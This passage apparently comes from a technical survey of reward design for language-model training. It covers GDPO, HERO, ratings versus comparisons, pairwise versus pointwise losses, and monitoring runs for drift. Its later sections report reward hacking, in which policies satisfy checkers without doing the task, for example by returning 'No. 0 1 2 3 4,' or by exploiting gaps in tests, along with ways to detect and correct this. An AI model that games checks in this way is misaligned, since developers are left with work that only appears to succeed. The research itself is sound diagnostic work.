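| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
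| Qwen3-4B, accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO produced shorter answers than GRPO and lost less accuracy. For the two larger models, the two methods scored within one point of each other on the other four mathematics benchmarks. With three rewards for programming (tests passed, length and absence of crashes), programs from both methods passed about the same share of tests, and GDPO's crashed less often.

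These experiments used only rule-based checks as rewards, so they don't show how GDPO works with a reward model. In many groups, a check gives every response the same score, and GDPO then ignores it. Reward-model scores nearly always differ within a group, so GDPO magnifies tiny differences just as GRPO does. Dividing the reward model's scores by one number for the whole dataset is safer here too.

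Other developers have adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains a search agent with a weighted sum of separately standardized rewards. *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generators, uses ordinary GRPO for a single reward and GDPO when a vision-language model scores several test points.

### Weights or a gate

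Liu and colleagues found that lowering a reward's weight does not reliably make it matter less than another reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the length reward at weights from 1 down to 0.25. Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 points. The model clearly wrote longer answers only at 0.25. Their explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right.

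Another reason applies to GRPO, which standardizes rewards after weighting them. On the hardest prompts, where every answer is wrong, only the length reward varies, so its weight has no effect. For example, with a weight of 0.25, two short and two long answers get rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1, 1, -1 and -1, the same as with a weight of 1. This can't explain the results for GDPO, which applies the weight after standardizing.

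Liu and colleagues then gated the length reward, giving it only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected.

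A gate's accuracy depends on the check it uses. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checks on 750 answers to mathematics problems whose solutions are hard to match automatically. The best rule-based check accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a low cutoff accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. If a developer uses the rule as a strict gate, about a third of the correct answers get zero reward, the same as wrong answers.

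### HERO

Tao and colleagues report that simply blending a check with a reward model made training unstable. Their alternative, hybrid ensemble reward optimization (HERO), keeps passes and fails apart but uses the reward model to grade the answers within each set. Let $m$ be an answer's position between the lowest reward-model score in its set (0) and the highest (1). Its reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases}-\alpha + 2\alpha m & \text{if the answer fails the check,}\\ 1-\beta_H + 2\beta_H m & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

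The paper writes $\beta_H$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. With $\alpha$ and $\beta_H$ both set to 0.05, the two correct answers in the worked example get 0.95 and 1.05, and the two failed answers get 0.05 and -0.05. Failed answers always score below correct ones as long as $\alpha + \beta_H$ is less than 1. HERO also weights each prompt between 0.5 and 2, with higher weights for prompts whose reward-model scores vary more.

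Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems, using AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks with answers that are easy to check, followed by averages on two that are hard to check:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
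| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in all six comparisons, and again in all six with a weaker model. The most convincing gains are on the hard benchmarks, where HERO scored 5 to 9 points higher than the check. But one of those benchmarks has only 250 problems with one answer each, so its scores have a standard error of about 3 points. The reward model's results in the second and third rows are identical on all four easy benchmarks, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

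In the paper's formula, the prompt weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so it cancels when standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The weight can affect training only if the implementation applies it to the advantages instead or skips the division. Tao and colleagues report that the weights raised scores from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easy benchmarks and from 69.4 to 73.2 on hard problems, so they may have done one of these.

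Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the limit on the reward model's influence when all answers to a prompt fail. Their rewards lie between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, but the division rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then influences the policy on that prompt as strongly as the check does elsewhere. The policy can therefore learn from groups that would otherwise give GRPO no training signal, but nothing confirms the reward model's scores on these prompts.

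In HERO, grading the failed answers helped more than grading the passes. When Tao and colleagues graded only the failures and left all passes at 1, results improved from 59.4 to 61.4 on easy problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on hard ones. A strict gate instead grades the passes and leaves the failures equal, so it makes the most sense when the check rarely rejects a correct answer. The best range width also depended on the check. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 worked best on problems with easily checked answers, and 0.1 or 0.2 worked best on a mixture. A 72-billion-parameter reward model did no better overall than the 7-billion-parameter one.

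### A gated score for a pointwise loss

These gating methods were built for online training, but a gated score can also go into an offline pointwise loss. For instance, a response could get 0 if it fails the check and $0.5 + 0.5q$ if it passes, where $q$ is the share of the reference policy's passing responses that the reward model scores no higher. Every pass then gets at least 0.5. If the reference policy passes with probability $p$ and ties among the passes are rare, the constant follows from

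$$Z(x) = (1-p) + 2\beta p\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - e^{1/(2\beta)}\big).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $Z(x)$ is 1.367 and the constant is 0.156. The best passing response has a target of 0.844, so the optimal policy makes it 5.4 times as likely as before. The worst passing response has a target of 0.344 and becomes 2.0 times as likely, while each failing response has a target of -0.156 and becomes 0.73 times as likely. The pass rate rises from 10% to 34%. The reward model affects only the order of the correct responses, and its scale has no effect. The developer still needs enough reference responses to estimate $p$, and enough passing ones to rank.

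## When comparisons are worth keeping

Most of the mixing methods above start from a score for each response. But a person who can't decide whether a poem deserves a 5 or a 6 may still know which of two poems is better, and the score they choose depends on how strict they are. Comparisons avoid both problems. The evidence for using comparisons is mixed for collecting labels and stronger for training reward models and policies.

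### Ratings and comparisons from people

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same responses agree. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently of the ratings, chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, with the higher rating winning and equal ratings counting as a tie. They had 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo:

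| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involve a tie. When neither method gave a tie, the two agreed 66% of the time for human annotators and 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

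People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same scoring puts agreement between people's ratings and comparisons at $40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1\%$. The two figures use different reference labels, so the match may be partly luck, but switching from ratings to comparisons seems to change the verdict about as much as switching annotators does.

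In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings, which appears to contradict this study. But their annotators compared responses they had already rated, so they could make their preferences match their ratings if they wanted to. Wang and colleagues also averaged the preferences over annotators, which removes much of the individual disagreement. Independent judgements could therefore still show low agreement.

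Neither study shows which kind of label is more accurate, because chat responses have no answer key. Bansal and colleagues looked instead at what each kind of label is good for. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to 553 new instructions. People then judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

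| | People compared the responses | People rated the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Comparisons helped twice as much as ratings when people evaluated the results by comparing them. When people evaluated by rating, ratings came out ahead by 0.7 points, which is well within the noise for 553 instructions. Chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 may therefore favor policies trained on comparisons, because they have a judge compare two responses.

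Comparisons also cost more than ratings. Bansal and colleagues paid \$150 for 24,600 ratings and \$600 for 46,500 comparisons, each of which took two queries, one with each response first. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, which the Bradley-Terry loss can't use, so a rating cost about 0.6 cents and a usable comparison about 2.4 cents.

### Judge models and irrelevant features

A judge model that reads two responses side by side can pick up small differences between them, including ones that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* using MT-Bench, a set of conversations with open-ended requests. They recorded which of two responses a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, be wordier or flatter the user, and the judge evaluated the pair again. They ran the test with both comparisons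 and ratings from 1 to 7, using four Llama and Qwen models as judges.

The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two, and in about 9% when they rated each one separately. The result hardly depended on the judge or the type of rewriting. On the whole, judges with at least 70 billion parameters were no more resistant than those with 3 billion.

In a second test, the judges assessed only how well responses followed formatting instructions. Both responses in each pair followed all the instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. Judges that rated each response separately gave both the same rating for 85% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the judge. Judges that compared the two responses called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties.

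Tripathi and colleagues conclude that ratings are more robust, and they are more robust to irrelevant features. But robustness doesn't show that ratings are accurate, since a judge that rated every response 5 would never change its verdict either. The researchers say the MT-Bench test doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose a judge values two responses at 5.2 and 5.4 and rounds both to 5. A comparison picks the second response, which is correct if the difference comes from a better explanation and wrong if it comes from a more confident tone. The ratings are the same in both cases, so they miss the difference.

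Jiang and colleagues' rubric judge benefited from that sensitivity, ranking far more pairs correctly when it read both responses together. The two findings are consistent if comparisons make a judge more sensitive to every difference. In that case, comparisons suit responses that differ in subtle but real ways, such as two competent essays. Separate scores are safer for a criterion that can be written down, like the formatting rules.

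### Learning a reward from score differences

Even a developer who already has scores can train a reward model on differences between them. Lee and colleagues ask when this helps. Their data contain $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ scored responses each, for a total of $N = N_xN_a$ scores. They assume that the average score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$r^\star(x,y) = f^\star(x,y) + b^\star(x).$$

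The first part, $f^\star$, is something that the reward model is able to learn. The second, $b^\star$, is a nuisance that can take any value for each prompt but is the same for all its responses. Pointwise regression fits the scores themselves, and difference regression fits the gaps between scores for the same prompt:

$$\text{pointwise: } \big(f(x,y_j) - r_j\big)^2, \qquad \text{difference: } \Big(\big[f(x,y_j)-f(x,y_k)\big] - \big[r_j-r_k\big]\Big)^2.$$

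A lenient and a harsh rater illustrate the problem. Suppose that the lenient one rates two essays, the harsh one rates two answers to a factual question, and the reward model has only one feature to work with, the length of the response:

| Prompt | Rater | Length | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | lenient | 300 words | 3 |
| Essay | lenient | 500 words | 2 |
| Factual question | harsh | 100 words | 2 |
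| Factual question | harsh | 300 words | 1 |

Both raters took off a point for 200 extra words, so difference regression gives a slope of -0.5 points per 100 words. Pointwise regression on the four ratings gives a flat line, because the longer responses happened to go to the lenient rater, which cancels out the penalty for length. If the lenient rater had given 4 and 3 instead, the line would slope upward and the reward model would score longer responses higher, while the slope from difference regression would stay at -0.5.

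Subtracting each prompt's average from the ratings isn't quite enough to solve this. The ratings become 0.5 and -0.5 for both prompts, and the pointwise slope becomes -0.25, half of what it should be. The developer also has to subtract each prompt's average from the model's predictions. Doing both is equivalent to difference regression, because for $n$ prediction errors $e_1,\dots,e_n$ on the same prompt,

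$$\sum_{j<k}(e_j-e_k)^2 = n\sum_{j}(e_j-\bar e)^2.$$

This identity also means that training on all pairs requires no more predictions than training on single responses, and that differencing is equivalent to pointwise regression with a free offset for each prompt. When a prompt has only one response, the offset absorbs the whole score and the model learns nothing from it.

Lee and colleagues derive upper limits on how far the predicted gaps between responses can be from the true ones. When the reward model is one of a finite set of candidates, the limits are as follows, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor:

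$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{difference: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{FR + \sigma^2}{N}.$$

Here $F$ is the largest value that a candidate can predict, $R$ is the largest possible score, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the best candidate fits the true scores, including the nuisance. More data can't reduce this term, which is absent for difference regression. The term with $R$ also shrinks faster for difference regression because it depends on the number of responses, not just the number of prompts. With eight responses per prompt, it is eight times smaller.

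Both bounds include the term $F^2/N_x$, because more responses to prompts already in the data add little information about new prompts. These are only upper bounds, so a higher one doesn't prove that a method does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case where pointwise regression chooses the wrong response, while difference regression almost certainly finds the best one given enough prompts.

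### When differencing costs more than it saves

If both raters are equally strict, differences between prompts contain useful information about length, but difference regression discards it. For the lengths in the table and equally noisy ratings, the slope from difference regression has twice the variance of the pointwise slope. If the two responses to each prompt differed by 20 words instead of 200, with the same average lengths, its variance would be 101 times that of the pointwise slope.

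Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. Difference regression removes the bias caused by the nuisance, but its variance depends on how much responses to the same prompt differ in the relevant features.

The tradeoff appears in artificial data with 200 prompts and eight responses each. Only one feature affects a response's true value, and responses to the same prompt usually share that feature. When each response has a 2% chance of differing from the prompt's usual kind, only about 15% of prompts contain both kinds, so most comparisons provide no information about the feature. Without a nuisance, pointwise regression led to better choices than difference regression in every run where the feature varied at all, but difference regression overtook it as the nuisance grew.

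The experiment with language models used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets covering chat, mathematics, programming and summaries. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three reward models scored them. Lee and colleagues then trained linear scorers on the Llama model's internal representation of each response, using 800 of the prompts. On the other 200, they measured regret, the gap between the highest available reward and the reward of the response the scorer picked.

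With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, difference regression had clearly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With few responses per prompt, it had no consistent advantage. This limits the result's practical value because preference datasets usually have only a handful of responses per prompt, though a developer who scores responses with a reward model can generate more. The labels may also have favored differencing, because reward-model scores shift from prompt to prompt and differencing removes that shift.

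Lee and colleagues also report an experiment closer to common practice, on reasoning steps in mathematics. A reward model trained on yes/no preferences between steps led to more correct final answers than one trained on the numerical values.

Like a Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on differences can still supply the scores for a pointwise policy loss.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses on the same pairs

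*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence for pairwise policy losses. It compares eight losses for offline training on preference pairs. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend on the difference between the winner's and loser's scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, with separate terms for the winner and the loser.

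The losses also score responses differently. Most use the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. ORPO and ASFT use the odds of a response, which are its probability divided by one minus its probability. SimPO uses the policy's log-probability averaged over the response's tokens, without a reference policy.

The researchers used each of the eight losses to train the same fine-tuned model on the same pairs. They tried at least six values of beta for each loss and usually several learning rates. They also added a beta to ORPO and ASFT, which originally had none. Such equal tuning is rare, and most comparisons come from the developers of one of the methods.

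Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena Hard with the four pairwise losses and between 13.5 and 17.3 with the four pointwise ones, up from 2.6 before preference training. None of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four produces a larger gap than this one. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

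The gap was much smaller in other settings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, the two groups' results overlapped. On Reddit summaries, models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of their comparisons, and the highest win rate, 92.6%, came from APO-Zero, a pointwise loss.

Mathematics provides a test without a judge model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on pairs of solutions and measured how often the final answers were correct on six benchmarks. In the cleanest comparisons, the pairwise and pointwise versions use the same score and differ only in how it enters the loss. AlphaPO and the forward-KL method are two further variants of DPO. The figures are average accuracies in percent:

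| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version did better in all six comparisons, although the differences for the 7B model are close to the variation between seeds. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 22.2 and 24.0, so using any of these losses helped far more than choosing pairwise over pointwise. That choice still had a more consistent effect than the choice of score.

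Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by the way each loss treats a prompt's average score. Take a pair with implicit rewards of 1 and -1, and another with 3 and 1. Both have the right order and a gap of 2, so DPO gives them the same small weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. Now take the pointwise loss

$$-\log\sigma(s_w) - \log\sigma(-s_l).$$

On the first pair, it pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal weights of 0.27. On the second, it pushes the winner up with a weight of 0.05 and the loser down with 0.73. This second update mostly lowers the average for the prompt, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly. In their view, this uses up capacity that the model could have used for pairs it still gets wrong.

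They argue that the effect is visible only on tasks of medium difficulty. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on hard tasks it has too little for either loss to do well. They report supporting evidence from tiny networks trained on artificial prompts, half of which gave a bonus to both responses. The explanation is plausible, but they classified tasks as easy, medium or hard after seeing the results, so it could have fit almost any pattern of gaps.

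Pairwise losses ignore any shift that changes both scores equally. This helps here because training isn't wasted on correcting the shift, but it also allows both likelihoods to fall.

These results are a good reason to use a pairwise loss when a developer has only preference pairs. They are much weaker evidence for using one when responses have real scores. The study's four pointwise losses had to treat every winner as good and every loser as bad. Cal-DPO, for example, gives every winner a target log-ratio of $1/(2\beta)$ and every loser a target of $-1/(2\beta)$, even if both responses are excellent. None of the four losses estimates a constant for each prompt. QRPO, which uses both scores and a per-prompt constant, matched or beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to offline training on fixed pairs.

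### Comparing responses during online training

In online training, a group of fresh responses needs rewards at every step, so the cost of judging them matters. A developer can have a judge model rate each response or compare every pair. Cheaper options are to compare each response with a single one from the group, called the pivot, or to have the judge rank three responses at a time. For a group of eight, the minimum costs are:

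| Method | Judge calls | Responses read in total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each response | 8 | 8 | The rating |
| Compare with a pivot | 7 | 14 | A win or loss against the pivot |
| Rank triplets that cover every pair | 11 | 33 | Share of comparisons won |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 56 | Share of comparisons won |

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses takes 120 judge calls, and this number grows with the square of the group size. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel a judge's preference for the first or second position, doubles the number of calls, whether responses are compared with a pivot or with each other.

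Comparing each response with a single pivot takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but the results can be uninformative. If the developer picks the pivot at random from the eight responses, it is the best or worst a quarter of the time. The other seven then all lose or all win, and the policy learns nothing about which of those seven are better. A judge that also reports how clearly each response wins or loses would avoid this.

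Comparisons within a group don't show whether the group as a whole is good. GRPO and similar algorithms subtract the group average anyway, so lacking this information hurts online training less than it would hurt an offline pointwise loss. The greater risk is that judges rarely declare ties. If eight responses are equally good and the judge still picks winners, the differences in reward come from the judge's quirks, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies them.

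Comparisons can also provide scores for a pointwise loss. If a judge compares a response with several responses from the reference policy, the response's share of wins estimates the quantile reward in QRPO. This keeps the judge's sensitivity to small differences and gives each response its own target.

The standard constant in QRPO is correct only if the reference policy's responses have quantile rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an unreliable judge narrows that spread. If the judge chose at random, every response would win half its comparisons on average. The correct constant would then be 0.5, but the standard one at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.770. Using it would give every response an average target of -0.27, and training would push each one toward 7% of its reference probability. The developer can check for this by having the judge compare reference responses with each other and looking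 at how their win shares are distributed.

### Choosing between scores and comparisons

The right form depends on what each source can measure, how many responses each prompt has, and whether a score means the same thing on different prompts. These choices apply separately to each source in a mixed run:

| Available data | Scores comparable across prompts? | Form to use |
|---|---|---|
| Results of a program's checks | Yes for a full pass; partly for the share of tests passed | Pointwise loss, with a constant for each prompt |
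| Ratings of many responses per prompt, with raters or standards that vary between prompts | No | Reward model trained on score differences; either kind of policy loss afterwards |
| Ratings of many responses per prompt, by consistent raters | Mostly | Pointwise regression for the reward model, especially if responses to the same prompt are very similar |
| One rating or thumbs-up per prompt | Only after correcting for raters and prompts | Pointwise loss, since there is nothing to compare |
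| Scores from a reward model that can also score new samples | No, but the shift cancels if the constant comes from the same model | Pointwise loss, with the constant or quantile estimated from those samples |
| A fixed set of preference pairs without scores | No scores to compare | Pairwise loss, or a Bradley-Terry reward model if the pairs have to join a pointwise mix |
| A judge for responses that differ in subtle ways | Often not, and ratings produce many ties | Comparisons, in both orders; win shares against reference responses if the loss is pointwise |
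| A judge for explicit criteria, such as formatting | Mostly | Separate scores, which allow ties and are harder to sway with tone or length |

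## Checking a combined run for gaming and drift

A policy can earn more reward during training while getting worse at the task the developer cares about, which researchers call reward hacking. Combining several reward sources makes this harder to notice, because a gain from one source can offset a loss from another in the total reward.

### A separate score for each source

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained small language models with a program that checks whether a response satisfies constraints on its form. Averaged over five training setups, the rate at which responses satisfied the constraints on a test set rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge model's rating of how well they answered the underlying request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. A developer who put both numbers on a scale from 0 to 100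 and tracked only their average would have seen it rise from 36.0 to 37.3.

The developer therefore needs held-out prompts and a separate score for every source. Applying a source outside its own prompts also helps. For example, a judge model can rate the readability of programs that only unit tests scored in training. All these scores should be raw, because GRPO's advantages average zero in every group and so can't show progress, and a quantile reward changes meaning whenever the developer updates the reference policy.

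Average reward-model scores are misleading if the mix of prompts changes. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that longer conversations with Meta's chat characters got systematically lower scores. When the developers selected difficult prompts by lowest average score, they got four times too many role-play and romance prompts. A safer measure is how often the policy's response outscores the starting model's response to the same prompt.

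Small held-out sets can also be misleading. With 400 prompts and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so a two-point drop may be noise. Noisy labels can hide an improvement. In *CharacterFlywheel*, training barely changed a reward model's accuracy on comparisons with one randomly chosen label each (from 59.0% to about 59–60%), but raised it from 66.8% to about 71% on comparisons where three annotators agreed.

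Reward models also go out of date. Meta trained one on data up to September 2024. On saved conversations, it agreed with 72.5% of annotators' choices in the September batch but only 57.5% in the December batch. On live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 51.3%, little better than chance. Training on the newer comparisons raised December accuracy to 74.2% on saved conversations and 66.9% on live chats. A developer who relies on an old reward model may see steady progress that current annotators would not confirm.

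If one source's score falls while the total rises, the developer should first check whether another source has a larger scale. If not, a gate or more prompts for the source whose score fell may help.

### Passing a check without doing the task

Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request with the constraint that the response include exactly five numbers. The model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this full marks, but three judge models gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10. The same model's answer to the request without the constraint had scored 9.33.

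The formula for the optimal policy shows how training can encourage such answers. Suppose that 10% of the reference policy's responses satisfy the constraint and that half of these are empty, while every response that breaks the constraint answers the request properly. With a reward of 1 for satisfying the constraint and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy satisfies it almost every time. But the share of proper answers falls from 95% to 50%, because an empty response that satisfies the constraint gets the same reward as a good one.

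To repair the reward, Yoon and colleagues use the reference policy to estimate whether a response fits the request. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token that the reference policy gives a response when it reads the request without the constraint. Before training, they generate one response to the full prompt and one to the request alone, and call their values $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. With $r_{\text{check}}$ for the share of constraints satisfied, the reward when $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$ is

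$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{check}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0,\\ r_{\text{check}} + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r_{\text{check}} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The upper limit is there because rewarding a high $\ell$ without one led the policy to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict. When every response in a group satisfies all the constraints, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small bonus of 0.1.

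With this reward, the rate of satisfied constraints rose to 34.6% and the quality rating to 4.59. The repair preserved quality but lost more than half of the gain on constraints. The clearest test is to measure quality only on prompts where the starting model failed the check and the trained model passed. Quality on these prompts fell by 2.05 points with the original reward and by 0.28 with the repaired one. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and one judge model provided the main quality ratings. The method also assumes that the starting model answers the unconstrained request well.

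Not every error in a check leads to gaming. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work in which verifier noise of up to 20% left validation reward within one point of clean training, and other work in which systematic errors caused delays, plateaus or collapse. If a program randomly accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a correct answer still earns 0.7 more on average than a wrong one. But if it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, the policy can earn full reward by producing that kind.

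*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage from checker errors by starting with an exact checker and introducing errors at single stages of the reward calculation. Training on a lenient checker produced a lower true reward than training on the exact one in every replication run, and the drop was significant in most runs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that one language model's reward from the check rose while its correctness fell, until a correction reversed the trend. Developers rarely have an exact checker, but they can keep some unit tests out of the reward. If programs pass many more of the training tests than of the hidden ones, the policy has probably learned to exploit gaps in the training tests.

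A policy can also game the form of its answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes policies that, on medical multiple-choice questions, gave the answer before reasoning or put their reasoning outside the required tags. Its remedy is to subtract penalties from the reward for such responses. The penalties are rules too, so the developer has to check that the policy doesn't learn to evade them.

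User ratings have similar weaknesses. *CharacterFlywheel* trained models to predict thumbs-ups but used the predictions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the useful clarifying question before it, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

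### Length and other surface features

Both people and reward models often prefer longer answers. To find out whether a policy has learned this preference, Matrenok and colleagues generated responses from the trained policy and compared their implicit rewards with their lengths. Some prompts need longer answers than others, so they standardized the length $L(y)$ for each prompt:

$$\tilde L(x,y) = \frac{L(y)-\mu_L(x)}{\sigma_L(x)},$$

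where $\mu_L(x)$ and $\sigma_L(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the reference policy's responses to that prompt. If those responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, a response of 300 tokens has a standardized length of 2. An upward trend between standardized length and implicit reward indicates that the policy favors length.

SimPO showed this trend about as strongly as DPO, although its responses were shorter on average, so a developer should track both average length and the trend. QRPO and REBEL showed little of the trend, but QRPO can still produce long answers. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons before length correction and 49.8% after it, the largest drop in the study.

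The finding depends on one reward model, ArmoRM, and Matrenok and colleagues observed that its length correction is incomplete on responses unlike those in its training data. A reward model with a stronger length bias would probably pass it on to QRPO as well. The implicit reward, as measured, also leaves out the per-prompt constant, which varies between prompts for DPO and can blur the trend. Sampling several responses per prompt and subtracting the prompt's average from both quantities would remove the constant.

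They also correct the reward-model scores themselves. They fit a line to the standardized scores and lengths of a model's responses, and with $k$ for its slope, the corrected score is

$$r_{\text{LC}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,\tilde L(x,y)\,\sigma_r(x),$$

where $\sigma_r(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reference responses' scores. If longer answers really are better, this correction removes some genuine improvement too.

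Other surface features need the same attention. *CharacterFlywheel* compares how often emojis, lists and stock phrases appear in winning and losing responses, and in the policy's output after each training stage. The reward model isn't always the cause of an increase. After the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and started cleaning the training prompts.

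### Over-optimization

As online training moves the policy away from the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, the policy produces more responses that the reward model scores too highly. The average score then keeps rising after true quality has started to fall, which researchers call over-optimization.

Offline training doesn't prevent this. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that the DPO and IPO losses restrain the policy only on responses in the dataset. At the start of training, this works much like the KL penalty, because the policy would write similar responses itself. Later, the policy writes different responses, which the loss doesn't cover.

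One study trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries, with a separate reward model standing in for true quality. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of the variants meant to prevent over-optimization reached their best win rate after 30% to 40% of the data. Their win rates then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model.

Nguyen and colleagues propose importance sampling, which weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, relative to the reference policy:

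$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;\epsilon\right).$$

The cap $\epsilon$ keeps a few pairs from dominating. In the strawberry example, the log-ratios of 3 and -2 give a weight of $e^{1} = 2.7$, unless the cap lowers it. If both log-probabilities drop by 10, the DPO loss is unchanged, but the weight falls to $e^{-19}$, or about 0.000000006. The pair then has almost no influence, so the method works like early stopping for pairs that the policy has moved away from, but doesn't restore the lost probability.

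With these weights, the win rate on summaries stayed level or kept improving. The gains in chat were smaller. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a DPO variant with a stronger penalty did slightly better than importance sampling (6.9% against 6.3%). The experiments cover only pairwise losses.

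Response quality may also peak early with pointwise losses. Matrenok and colleagues saved five checkpoints during each pass through the data and scored fresh responses from each. For QRPO, the best chat checkpoint came between 21% and 42% of the way through in all four combinations of model and dataset. The offline loss doesn't reveal this peak, so developers need to generate and score new responses during training. If quality has started to fall, they can return to the best checkpoint, raise beta, or collect new responses from the latest policy.

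### A judge that did not train the policy

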